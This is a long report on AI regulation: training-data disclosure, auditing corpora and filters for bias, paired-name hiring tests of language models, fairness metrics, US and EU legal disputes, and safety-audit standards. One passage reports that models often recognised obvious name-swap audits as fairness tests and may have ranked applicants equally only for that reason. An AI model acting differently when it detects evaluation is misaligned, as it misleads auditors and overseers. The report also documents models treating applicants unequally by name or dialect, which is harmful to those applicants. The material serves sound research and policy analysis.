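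Disclosure could still work indirectly. A developer that must publicly describe how it removes illegal content has to either have a method or admit that it has none, and its lawyers will presumably ask about this before the summary is published. Researchers can also use a summary to decide where to look. AI researchers and two organisations argued in a brief to the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and test questions the model has already seen, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Finding any of these usually takes more than a summary, but a named dataset at least gives researchers something to search.

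A better test would be to compare the same developer's summaries over several years and see whether it dropped sources or changed its filtering after criticism. This will soon be possible because the EU rules require a developer that keeps training a model on new data to update its summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant, and to link to the earlier versions.

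## Checking training data for unfairness

Training data can be unfair to some groups of people even when the developer discloses every source. A law against unfair data could impose at least four requirements. It could require that the data include enough text by or about each group, or that it exclude demeaning content such as slurs and stereotypes. It could also require developers to obtain data lawfully and treat the people who write or label it decently. Or it could set no rules for the contents and require only that the data produce a model that treats people fairly.

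These demands can conflict. A developer that licenses a newspaper archive from the 1950s has sourced it lawfully, but the archive probably quotes few women and repeats the stereotypes of its time. Deleting every document that contains a slur makes a corpus less demeaning, but also removes people's accounts of being called the word. Two linguistics students ran into this problem when they judged 500 sentences from the web for *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026). They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities, and to keep 22 because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Both sets of sentences included advertisements for sexual services.

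### What the rules require

In its 2023 text, the European Parliament told developers to examine their data sources for bias, but did not specify which of these four things it meant. The closest binding rule is Article 10 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's first reading* (2026), developers of these systems must detect, prevent and correct biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The data must also be sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

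A company that builds a high-risk system on another developer's foundation model is itself responsible for checking the training data for bias, although it has probably never seen the text the model was trained on. The Act requires the company and the developer to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the company needs to comply, but a developer that never checked its training data for bias will have little information about it to provide.

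According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, for some systems until 2028. This package of amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, also changed who may use sensitive personal data to look for bias. EU privacy law generally forbids companies to process data on ethnic origin, religion, health and similar matters. But a company can hardly tell whether its system disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to that group. The original Act therefore made an exception, limited to developers of high-risk systems.

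The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends the exception to companies that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of all other AI systems and models. It therefore covers developers of foundation models, if the bias they are looking for could cause one of the harms that Article 10 lists. They must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
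- The developer limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The developer records why it needed the data.

The regulation adds that, except for developers of high-risk systems, the permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction". A foundation model developer may therefore look for bias in this way but does not have to.

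China's rules are the most specific. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025, requires a company to sample each data source before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use the source. It must then filter all the data and have people check at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images, audio and video), of which 96% must pass. It must also check at least 10% of the data with keyword lists or automatic classifiers, and 98% must pass.

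The definition of illegal and unhealthy content covers 29 risks. Nine are kinds of discrimination, including discrimination by ethnicity, belief, gender, age and health. Others are political, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. The translators, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), question how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures. CSET's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation of a draft companion standard, warns that safety there includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule.

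A random sample of 4,000 is large enough to estimate the pass rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the pass rate pools all 29 risks, so a corpus can pass with 160 failures in the sample even if all 160 are sexist. The standard also requires several sources for each language but sets no target for representation, so a corpus with no text by women could pass.

### Going through a corpus

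None of these laws specifies how to check a foundation model's corpus for bias, but recent studies demonstrate most of the steps. The developer first lists its sources and records what each contains, in which languages and from which years. It also needs to keep the unfiltered data, or at least a sample, because auditing a filter requires examining what it removed.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, in 12 open corpora. They suggest that how much of it a corpus contains may depend more on the choice of sources than on filtering, because transcripts of everyday speech are scarce online.

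The next step is to draw a sample. Deas and colleagues searched eight corpora in full and took 250-gigabyte samples from the other four corpora, which hold 3 billion to 49 billion documents each. A simple random sample works poorly for small groups. If one document in a thousand is in a dialect, 4,000 random documents will include about four. The developer can instead use a classifier to find likely dialect documents, then sample those separately.

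The classifier also needs checking. Deas and colleagues used one that labelled between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in each corpus as African American Language, except in a corpus of educational text, where the share was even lower. Three native speakers then read 1,054 of the texts it had labelled this way in C4, a widely used corpus of web pages. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of the errors were lists of search terms or rap artists' names, so the real share of African American Language may be even lower than the classifier's results suggest.

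Even the texts that did contain dialect features were often poor examples of the dialect. In the filtered version of C4, the readers thought 51% of these texts were unlikely to be by native speakers. Some were social media posts by companies imitating the dialect. Simply counting matches would include such texts and overstate how well the dialect is represented.

The developer then audits its filters. Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, 50,000 of them in a minority dialect. A quality filter, meant to discard badly written or useless text, removes 40% of the dialect documents and 20% of the rest.

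| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect documents | 50,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Other documents | 950,000 | 190,000 | 760,000 |
| All documents | 1,000,000 | 210,000 | 790,000 |
| Dialect's share | 5% | | 3.8% |

The new share is 30,000 / 790,000 = 3.8%. The dialect's share has fallen by about a quarter, which the overall removal rate of 21% does not show. A second filter with the same removal rates would leave 18,000 dialect documents out of 626,000, or 2.9%. A developer that runs several filters in a row therefore has to measure their combined effect.

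The makers of the C4 corpus deleted every page that contained a word on a block list. Deas and colleagues found that this cut the number of documents labelled as African American Language by 37%, from 447,032 to 280,604, while the whole corpus shrank by only 8%, from 395 million to 365 million. They also tested 16 newer automatic filters, and 13 were more likely to keep mainstream English than African American Language.

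Different filters affect different groups. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran seven filters on web pages that mention people with Wikipedia entries. The C4 block list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Part of this gap is probably because the list targets pornography, and "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed. A quality filter instead removed more of the mentions of Western men (45%) than of Western women (33%). It was also bad at removing harmful content, leaving 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged.

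Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found that the same block list flagged 77% of sentences mentioning transgender people, against 49% of sentences describing people as cisgender (not transgender). Both percentages cover only sentences that at least one of four filters had already flagged, so they do not show how often the list removes mentions of either group from the web as a whole. The two students would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged content they judged, but the researchers had chosen many of the sentences because the automatic systems disagreed on them, so the true error rate could be lower.

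After this first stage of training, developers tune the model on people's labels and ratings, which are also training data. China's standard requires companies to train and test the people who label data, to have someone else review their work, and to check every safety label. These checks measure competence and would not reveal whether raters rate an answer lower because it is in dialect. A developer could test for this by having raters score pairs of answers with the same content, one in dialect and one not.

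Raters may also disagree for good reason. The three native speakers in *Data Caricatures* largely agreed on whether a native speaker had written a text, but agreed no more than chance on whether it reinforced stereotypes. Averaging their ratings would hide that disagreement.

Unbiased ratings may not be enough to make a model fair. In the job-title experiments of *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (2025), training a model on preferences between answers failed to control gender stereotypes, while training it on example answers succeeded. The experiments fine-tuned only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

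To correct a shortfall, the developer can add data or change how often the model trains on existing data. In the worked example, restoring the dialect to 5% takes 40,000 dialect documents alongside the 760,000 others. The developer could collect 10,000 more, put back 10,000 good ones that the filter removed, or train the model on some of the surviving documents twice. Repetition is the cheapest option, but it adds no new information and makes the model more likely to memorise passages.

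Finally, the developer documents the results. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues recommend publishing a filter's word list and how often the filter flags each group. In practice, developers disclose far less. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found that several, including those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any method of filtering out harmful content. Google's report on its Gemma models described the filtering in a few general sentences.

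### How far the data explains the behaviour

Checking training data for unfairness is most useful if fairer data makes a fairer model. There is strong evidence that data contributes to bias, but much weaker evidence that fixing the data is enough to make a model fair.

The largest study here, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), used classifiers to label the perceived gender and ethnicity of people throughout a dataset of captioned web images. Men, and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern, appeared with crime-related content more often than expected. How often each gender appeared alongside words for particular categories of people predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the images. This correlation is strong, but it doesn't prove that the data caused the bias.

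A stronger test is to change the data and train again. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) start from a saved intermediate version of a language model and select test questions on which it shows a bias, such as doing better when a pronoun fits the stereotype of a profession. They find documents in the next batch of training data that mention those professions, swap the gender of the pronouns, and retrain on the edited batch. They compare the result with the original model, which was trained on the unedited batch. They conclude that the documents they could identify do not fully explain the model's biases. They edited only part of the data, so other documents could still be the cause. But a developer can't expect to remove a bias just by finding and fixing the obvious passages.

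Changing the whole corpus works better, at least in small models. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers added a gender-flipped copy of every sentence containing a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% larger. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but came close to normal performance with longer training, and its bias no longer grew steadily as it had without the added sentences. Duplicating the same number of random sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the improvement probably came from the gender balance rather than the extra text.

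If the same proportion held for the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, this remedy would increase its training data from 15 trillion to almost 24 trillion tokens and its training compute from 3.6 × 10^25 to 5.7 × 10^25 operations. Flipping half of the gendered sentences instead of copying them all would avoid the extra training, though the BabyLM experiment did not test that. Either method suits gender much better than dialect or religion, where there is usually no single word to swap.

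If a rule requires fair behaviour, the developer must therefore test the model's outputs, as the next section describes, as well as check the corpus. The corpus check is still useful because it can show where a bias came from and what to change.

### Scale, labels and competing aims

A developer can check a corpus of 15 trillion tokens by sampling it, because the precision of a sample depends on its own size and hardly at all on the size of the corpus. With 400 documents from each group, a developer could estimate each removal rate to within about five percentage points, which is enough to detect the gap between 20% and 40% in the worked example. Scale is a bigger obstacle to finding the right remedy, because retraining a large model on every possible mixture of data would cost too much. Developers rely on rules of thumb or small experiments instead, according to *Causal methods for LLM development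 and evaluation* (2026), and what works in a small model may not work in a large one.

Missing labels make training data hard to check for unfairness. Web pages rarely state the author's ethnicity or gender, so researchers use substitutes such as dialect or the names of people mentioned. Dialect is evidence about the author, while names indicate whom the text is about, and anyone can write a newspaper article about a Black politician. A developer can use several substitutes, have members of the group being studied check a sample, and publish the error rate. For some groups, such as disabled authors who don't mention their disability, no substitute works well.

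Privacy law limits how far developers can fill in the missing labels. In a January 2026 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities recommended that companies use sensitive data for bias checks only where strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, as the National Law Review reported. The final regulation kept that test. Two of its conditions make repeated independent audits harder. No other party may access the data, so a developer probably can't give an outside auditor the labelled records, though the auditor could still review the method and the totals. The developer must also delete the data after correcting the bias, so it may have to label people again for the next model. Sex and age are not among the legally sensitive categories, so checks on those are subject only to the ordinary privacy rules.

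How much of a corpus each group should have depends on the population used as a benchmark. Black Americans make up roughly 14% of the US population but only about 3% of the world's English speakers, and not all of them use African American Language. The choice of benchmark makes no practical difference when the measured share is below 0.2%, but it would at 4%, which lies between the two figures. Lawmakers could avoid choosing a benchmark by requiring developers to report each group's share before and after filtering and to explain any large fall. These reports would reveal a filter that removes too much of a group's text, but not a corpus that had little of it to begin with.

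Filtering for quality or safety can affect groups unequally for good reasons. Suppose reviewers of the worked example decide that 20% of the documents in each group are worthless, and that the filter removed all of these. The filter then also wrongly removed 10,000 good dialect documents, a quarter of the good ones, and no good documents from the rest. But if 40% of the dialect documents were machine-generated spam, the same removal rates could be entirely justified. This is realistic, because the native speakers thought that many of the supposed dialect texts in C4 were not written by a human. The block list also removed many texts that they found inappropriate or stereotyped. An auditor should therefore compare how often the filter removes good documents from each group, and members of the group should help decide which documents are good.

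Speakers of a dialect do not always want developers to collect more text in it. Deas and colleagues warn that collecting such text without the speakers' consent can invade their privacy, and cite research in which African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English. For those users, the developer needs enough authentic text for the model to understand the dialect, without adding imitations that would teach it to caricature them.

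## Testing a model for unequal treatment

A developer can balance its training data and still release a model that treats people differently, because later tuning and customers' instructions also change how the model answers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports résumé tests on fourteen models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured applicants with typically White names, while GPT-4o mini, from 2024, favoured those with typically Black names. GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026, showed no clear preference. The researchers suspect that changes in the later tuning caused these shifts. A regulator could hardly have predicted them from a description of the training data, and so has to look at a model's outputs to learn how it treats people.

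### Three ways to test outputs

Testers can use paired prompts to check a language model for unequal treatment, a method borrowed from economists' studies of employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent made-up résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. To test a language model, the tester writes an application, makes a copy that differs only in the name, and asks the model about each separately. Any consistent difference between the model's answers must come from the name.

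Gao and colleagues wrote 24,024 such pairs for 6,006 real US job postings, told each model to act as a hiring manager, and had it answer yes or no. Only pairs with two different answers count towards the gap. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White-named applicant got a yes, c the number in which only the Black-named applicant did, and n the number of all pairs, then

gap = (b − c) / n.

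For GPT-3.5 Turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, which gives 510 / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White names. McNemar's test then checks whether chance could explain the imbalance:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

Question sets that test for stereotypes are cheaper to run. The best known is BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for QA. A question of this type might describe an old woman and a young man in a phone shop and ask which of them struggles with technology. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds the missing information, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, to catch models that give the "not enough information" answer by default.

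Developers' reports have relied heavily on this benchmark. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, included BBQ results, and both models scored above 90% on the ambiguous questions. Scores that high leave little room to tell a fairer model from a less fair one. The questions are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data. Even a perfect score would only show that the model avoids stereotypes on test questions, which is weak evidence about how it ranks job applicants.

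The third method is to compare real decisions across groups. It comes closest to measuring actual harm, but only the company using the model has the records, and someone must first decide which rates should be equal.

### Equal in what respect?

Three measures are common. For a screen that accepts or rejects people from groups A and B, they are:

- Equal selection rates: P(accepted | A) = P(accepted | B).
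- Equal error rates: P(accepted | qualified, A) = P(accepted | qualified, B), and the same for unqualified people.
- Equal precision: P(qualified | accepted, A) = P(qualified | accepted, B).

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B are qualified. The screen accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are the same for each group.

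| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 400 of 500 | 160 of 200 |
| Unqualified people accepted | 50 of 500 | 80 of 800 |
| All accepted | 450 | 240 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 24% |
| Precision | 89% | 67% |

The screen fails the other two measures. Group B's selection rate is 53% of group A's, well below the 80% that US agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. A third of the people accepted from group B are unqualified, compared with a ninth from group A, and an employer who notices this may start to distrust everyone accepted from group B.

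Adjusting the screen to close one gap between the groups opens or widens another. To bring group B's precision up to 89% while still accepting 160 qualified people, the screen could accept only 20 of the group's unqualified members, or 2.5%. An unqualified person in group A would then be four times as likely to be accepted as one in group B. To bring group B's selection rate up to 45%, the screen would have to accept 450 people from a group with only 200 qualified members, so its precision for that group could not exceed 44%.

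The reason is visible in the formula for precision. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, t the acceptance rate for qualified people and f the rate for unqualified people, then

precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If a screen accepts qualified people at the same rate (t) in both groups, and unqualified people at the same rate (f), but the share of people who are qualified (p) differs, then precision, the share of accepted people who are qualified, must also differ unless the screen accepts no unqualified people. Chouldechova (2017) proved in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that such criteria cannot all hold when the groups' underlying rates differ. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proved a similar result for two conditions on scores. The first is that a score of 70% should mean a 70% chance in every group, and the second is that people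 with the same actual outcome should get the same average score regardless of group. Both conditions can hold only if the groups have equal rates or the prediction is perfect.

Both papers grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that the tool wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. The two sides used different measures, and the theorems explain how both sets of figures could be correct.

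One reply is to stop trying to equalise the rates. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) argues that a single cut-off treats people with the same estimated risk alike, whereas equal selection or error rates generally require a different cut-off for each group. The argument is persuasive if the estimates are sound. But the courts' data record rearrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol, and an employer's record of who was "qualified" may come from managers who underrated one group. In that case, the figure of 200 in the example is the result of unfair treatment.

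Another reply is that the conflict is often small. If group B had 450 qualified applicants instead of 200, the same screen would have a precision of 87% for group B, only two points below group A. A more accurate screen also narrows the gap. In the original example, a screen that accepted 1% of unqualified people would have a precision of 99% for group A and 95% for group B, though it would still select 41% of group A and 17% of group B.

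Paired prompts avoid the conflict because they give both applicants equal qualifications. This is also their main limitation, because the screen in the table could ignore names, pass every paired test, and still accept group B at about half the rate of group A.

### What tests of recent models have found

Gao and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 or later, and none significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 percentage points, and seven of these results remained significant after a correction for testing many models at once. Ten of the 12 models from the same period that they tested for gender favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by as much as 5.8 points. For comparison, a large field experiment at 108 big American companies found that human recruiters favoured White names by 1.6 points.

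These gaps are small for one applicant but add up when many employers use the same model. A one-percentage-point gap across 100,000 applicants from each group means 1,000 fewer callbacks for one group. The finding that the bias has reversed since 2023 is less certain than the individual results because it relies on a single 2023 model.

Five newer models treated applicants with different names almost equally. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, and three closed ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They put 40 names on each of 12 base applications per field and asked for a rating, a yes-or-no decision or a ranking of four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction. The models rated Black-named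 applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale.

Finding no difference means little unless the test could have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added artificial disparities to the triage rankings. Their method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. It would probably have detected a large bias from names in their data, but could have missed a small one.

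Their study is at least as useful for what it shows about testing. When a model was given four copies of one application under names from four racial groups, it ranked them equal every time. It did the same when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Asked in a separate session what the request was for, the models volunteered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. For the main ranking test, the researchers mixed applications of different quality and balanced the names across them. Only 2% of the volunteered answers identified that as a fairness test. An auditor who shows models obvious copies side by side may therefore get equal rankings only because the models recognise the test.

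The candidate listed first also gained about a tenth of a place, an effect as large as any the researchers measured for race. A tester who always lists White names first would therefore find a bias that isn't there. The researchers nearly made a similar mistake when rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. They then noticed that the two groups had received different applications, and after they corrected this, the effect was 0.01 points.

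Names are also a weak signal of a candidate's group, and stronger signals can give quite different results. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models, including Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-R1, with job advertisements worded in different ways. Assertive wording lowered recruiter scores for women, with an effect size of 0.31 out of a maximum of 1. Subtly exclusionary wording lowered scores for non-White candidates much more, with effect sizes of 0.65 to 0.76. The effects came mainly from explicit labels stating the candidate's group, which real applications often lack.

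A model can still treat people unequally when names and labels are removed. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and in which the wording of anonymised résumés revealed candidates' identities. It also describes a study that used 42 prompt templates to ask models for advice, in which names associated with Black women received the least favourable answers. The audits used different models, cues and tasks, so nobody can average their results into one verdict on whether language models discriminate.

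### Certifying a model before anyone knows its use

Testers can try to reproduce the single task a hiring tool performs, but a foundation model may screen tenants in one product and draft school reports in another. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that a model cleared in one format "carries no certificate" for other formats a company might use.

The company building on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the end user doesn't see. An employer might tell the model to prefer candidates with no career breaks, which would put many mothers at a disadvantage even if the model was fair when the developer released it. The developer cannot test the effect of such instructions before they are written.

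Testing in several languages multiplies the work, because American name tests can reveal little about caste in Hindi or North African surnames in French, and each country needs its own names and groups. With ten uses, 20 languages and five groups, a developer would have 1,000 combinations to test before accounting for different system prompts. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 would look biased by chance even if the model were fair. Correcting for that makes real but small biases harder to find.

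A certificate could still be useful if it covered a specific version of the model and a stated use and language. The developer could run such tests for the most common uses and publish the prompts, and the deployer (the company that uses the model in its product or operations) could then repeat the tests with its own system prompt and applicants. For this to work, the law has to specify who is responsible for what.

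Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires courts in discrimination cases to divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for. Neither side can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

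The law does not cover a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for decisions on matters such as jobs, loans or housing, and its usage policy forbids using its output for them. If an employer ignores the policy and pastes résumés into the chatbot, the employer is responsible. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it rewards the developer for writing a prohibition rather than for testing whether its model ranks people fairly, even though the developer is best placed to fix the model.

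### The dispute over what counts as fair

Colorado originally went much further with its 2024 law, SB 24-205, which required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. This included unlawful "differential treatment or impact" on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability. The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) explains that the definition exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

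The case for a duty to test for unequal treatment is that a rejected applicant sees only one decision and can't tell whether the system treats a whole group worse. The developer and the employer can test for that, but they have little reason to do so unless it is required. A single model can also repeat the same bias across thousands of employers, whereas the prejudices of human recruiters would vary.

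xAI sued to block the law in April 2026, arguing that it would force the company to retrain or constrain its Grok model to express the state's views on fairness. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. It argued that the law obliged companies to discriminate, by making them guard against unintended unequal effects while permitting some discrimination in favour of diversity. Prentzel (2026), in *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*, quotes its complaint that the law put preferred groups ahead of "accurate and merit-based outputs".

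The worked example illustrates the Justice Department's concern. A developer who feared liability for the gap between 45% and 24% could close it only by accepting unqualified people from group B more readily than unqualified people from group A, or by rejecting qualified people from group A. But the 2024 law covered only unlawful effects and required reasonable care, not equal selection rates. A developer could have met much of that duty by testing whether names, dialect or irrelevant details changed the model's decisions.

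Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Developers must instead tell deployers about intended uses, known limitations and, as far as they know, the kinds of training data. People who receive an adverse decision can correct wrong data and ask for a human review, where commercially reasonable. The new law does not require anyone to test for bias, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

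The state adopted detailed rules for the new law on 19 November 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but enforcement may start later. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days after the adoption of the final rules to seek an injunction, and that a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) had asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

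The federal government has set its own fairness standard for the models it buys. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, and a model that would celebrate the achievements of other races but not of white people. The second example is a failed paired test, and people on either side of the dispute could object to that result. The order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make a model ideological, but many supporters of anti-discrimination duties regard them as descriptions of fact.

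The order relies mostly on disclosure. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to ask sellers for a usage policy, a model card or similar document, user guides and a way to report biased outputs. Agencies may also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics, and for any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. A seller that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model. The guidance sets no passing score, and it expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it.

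In a political paired test, a tester might ask a model for one essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and another against it, then compare their quality and number of caveats. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. Paired tests suit questions of value better than questions of fact. If one prompt asks for the evidence that vaccines cause autism and the other for the evidence that they don't, equally supportive answers would be neutral but would violate the order's requirement of truthfulness.

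In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed extending the argument beyond government purchasing. Under its draft statement, secretly steering a model away from the accurate answers users expect would probably count as deception, even if a state law prompted the change, according to Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The objection also applies to Colorado's replacement law, because developers who are liable for discrimination by their customers could be tempted to adjust outputs quietly, according to the National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026).

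Moriarty (2026) replies in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the original Colorado law never expressly required ideological bias, and that the FTC offers no real argument for overriding state law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". xAI says something similar about Colorado.

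The two camps come closest to agreeing on paired tests. A model that marks an applicant down for having a Black name breaks anti-discrimination law. Marking the applicant up for it conflicts with the federal demand for merit and, in most cases, breaks the same law. Regulators could require developers to test for both without deciding whether selection rates of 45% and 24% are fair.

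## Choosing the standard a safety audit applies

An auditor judging how well a developer manages the risks of its models needs a standard to check against. A paired hiring test has one built in, since both applicants should get the same answer, but a safety audit does not. The three candidates are the developer's own safety framework, the duties in a statute, and technical standards from outside bodies.

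For example, to assess the risk that a model breaks into computer networks on its own, an auditor applying the developer's safety framework checks whether the developer did what it promised to do about hacking. The promises fit the developer's models, and the developer can revise them as fast as the models change, but it can also choose promises that are easy to keep.

An auditor applying a statute checks whether the developer published a framework, released a report with each model and reported incidents on time. These duties are the same for every company the law covers, and elected lawmakers chose them. But none of them limits the capabilities a model is allowed to have.

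Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives two examples of outside standards: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US government's standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard. Both cover how a company organises its risk management, such as who is responsible and what records it keeps. Developers can't rewrite them to suit themselves, and auditors already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. But a certified company could still train a model that can break into networks, because neither document limits that ability.

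California's SB 53 combines the developer's own commitments, legal requirements and outside standards. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework, so violating its own framework is also illegal. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. Illinois's auditors will check compliance with that state's act, so they will spend much of their time checking whether the company kept its own commitments.

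### What developers have to write

SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework. The central ones are how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The others are outside standards, third-party assessors, protection of unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, the risks of internal use, and when to update the framework. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law does not prescribe one, so a developer that describes a very limited role for outside assessors has arguably complied.

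In the shorter transparency report, every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent of third-party involvement, and the other steps they took to follow the framework. They may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

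New York and Illinois require much the same documents, according to DLA Piper (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers release the same models everywhere.

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice applies to developers of models with systemic risk. Signatories must define tiers of risk, justify where they draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk, and estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. For each model, they must send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified evaluators.

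| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Ten topics, public | Similar, public | Similar, public | Risk tiers with reasons; full text to the AI Office, public summary where needed |
| Report on each model | Public; risk summaries from large developers | Similar | Similar | Full risk case to the AI Office, public summary where needed |
| Smallest harm covered | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Same | Same | No number |
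| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The EU regulator sees much more than an American regulator does, although the public may see more in America than in Europe. An auditor would prefer the EU documents because they state what would prove the developer wrong, so the auditor knows what to look for.

### How large a disaster and how fast a report

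New York's original bill covered "critical harm" to 100 or more people, and the 2026 amendments lowered the figure to California's "more than 50". An attack that killed 80 people would meet the new threshold but not the old one. Both versions set $1 billion in damage as the alternative threshold. Because the state laws count only harm from a single incident, a model that helped with a hundred separate $20 million frauds would not meet the threshold, even though the losses would total $2 billion.

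Companies may set a much higher threshold than the law does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Damage of $5 billion from a cyberattack would be five times the statutory minimum but far below OpenAI's. OpenAI adds that its safeguards also address many smaller harms, but an auditor would still have to ask whether thresholds designed around thousands of deaths can satisfy a law whose threshold is 50.

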